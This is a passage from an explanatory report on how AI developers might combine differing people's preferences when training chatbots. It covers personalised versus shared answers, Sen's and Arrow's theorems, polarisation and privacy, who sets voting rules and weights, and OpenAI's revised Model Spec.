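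The claim is too strong if users don't have to share an answer, because a single chatbot with a rater-specific reward model can give different people different answers. The developer also doesn't have to compare different people's scores, since each person's answer depends only on their own preferences.

### Objections to private answers

The main difficulty is that a private answer can affect other people. Someone might want help deceiving a relative, or insults about an ethnic group to post online. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may want to rule some things out, and favour systems that people can adapt to many perspectives within an acceptable range. This works well for most matters of style, but the range is a shared decision, so the conflict returns when people disagree about its limits. Developers also have to check that the limits survive training on users' tastes. In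 tests by Dong and colleagues, such training made a reward model worse at recognising safe answers.

People may also care about what other people's chatbots tell them. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this can create a conflict between personal freedom and unanimous agreement. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to RLHF. Suppose Ruth dislikes crude jokes and Omar enjoys them, and consider three possibilities:

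| | Ruth's ranking | Omar's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gets crude jokes | 1st | 3rd |
| Only Ruth gets them | 2nd | 1st |
| Only Omar gets them | 3rd | 2nd |

If each of them controls their own chatbot, Ruth will refuse the jokes and Omar will accept them. But both would prefer that only Ruth got the jokes. Ruth thinks Omar would enjoy them too much, and Omar would like to see her shocked. Mishra concludes that a democratic process can't produce one model that respects everyone's private preferences, and recommends models aligned to narrower groups. A developer can avoid the conflict by ignoring what people want for other people's chatbots. That seems right for jokes, but not when someone else's chatbot is helping to write a threat.

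Another objection is that personalised answers could divide people. Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and that this has led to calls to limit it. One response is to adapt tone, length and format but give everyone the same facts. This works less well for questions about politics or religion, where choosing which facts to emphasise is part of the answer.

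Giving everyone the same answer can narrow what people see too. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of language models' and Americans' answers to survey questions, where 0 means identical. Alignment training increased the distance from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. The study measured models' answers, not their effects on readers, so it doesn't establish which kind of system would polarise people more.

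Privacy is harder to protect in a chatbot than in a training dataset, where random codes can replace names. A chatbot that adapts to a user has to link the learned preferences to that user's account. Those preferences may reveal the user's politics or religion even if the user never mentioned either. Storing them on the user's device and letting the user inspect or delete them would reduce the risk. Letting people decline personalisation would also be reasonable, though they would then get the pooled model and its bias towards the majority.

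Conitzer and colleagues consider going further and building separate AI systems for different groups. They point out that this could divide people unnecessarily and isn't always possible, since a national government, for example, may need one system for all its citizens. Separate systems may also have to deal with one another, and their different goals could bring them into conflict.

### Who chooses the rule and the weights

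The weight each person gets can matter as much as the rule. In the five-person example, counting person 5 twice would raise Y's mean above Z's, so the mean would choose the same answer as max-min. Voting on the rule wouldn't give a neutral result. If the five people already knew their scores, the three who prefer X could vote for majority rule and get X. They might choose a different rule if they had to decide before knowing which side of future disputes they would be on.

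Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, can't identify one correct rule, but it shows which desirable properties each rule lacks. Its best-known result, Arrow's theorem, concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. If such a rule always respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two, then one person must be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Mishra infers that no unique voting rule can align AI democratically.

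Some rules are still better than others. Conitzer and colleagues explain that developers can avoid dictatorship by letting the ranking of two options depend partly on other options, as the Borda count does. Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. The mean and max-min rules avoid the theorem's result by using scores, but this works only if different people's scores are comparable.

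The theory also separates the people who supply training data from the people whose preferences should count. Conitzer and colleagues propose training a model to predict a person's rating from that person's characteristics. The developer would then draw a sample of characteristics that represents everyone the system affects, predict a rating for each set, and combine the predictions with a stated rule. This resembles choosing a jury's seats, except that the seats match the affected population. The method depends on accurate predictions for people who never rated anything, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic profiles did little to improve such predictions.

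Someone must still decide who is affected and whether some people's judgements should count for more. Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting a representative group, as citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives to give feedback. They leave open whether the democratic norm of equal votes should apply, since a developer may want to give experienced raters more weight. Mishra wants developers to publish their voting rules alongside their models, because two companies whose raters have identical preferences could still produce different models by using different rules. Outsiders could then check a developer's rule, but publication wouldn't give them a say in choosing it.

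### How OpenAI handles differing users

In OpenAI's public account, how a model should treat different users depends on instructions and context. On 29 October 2026, the company revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers. A new section of the spec covers how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's view of what a person wants.

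OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style, which should now depend more on users' preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

This arrangement combines private answers with shared limits set by OpenAI. It differs from the methods covered in this report because a model can follow a user's instructions and memories without a separate reward for that user. The Spec describes intended behaviour, so it doesn't show how OpenAI trains its reward models or whether any of them distinguish between raters. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".
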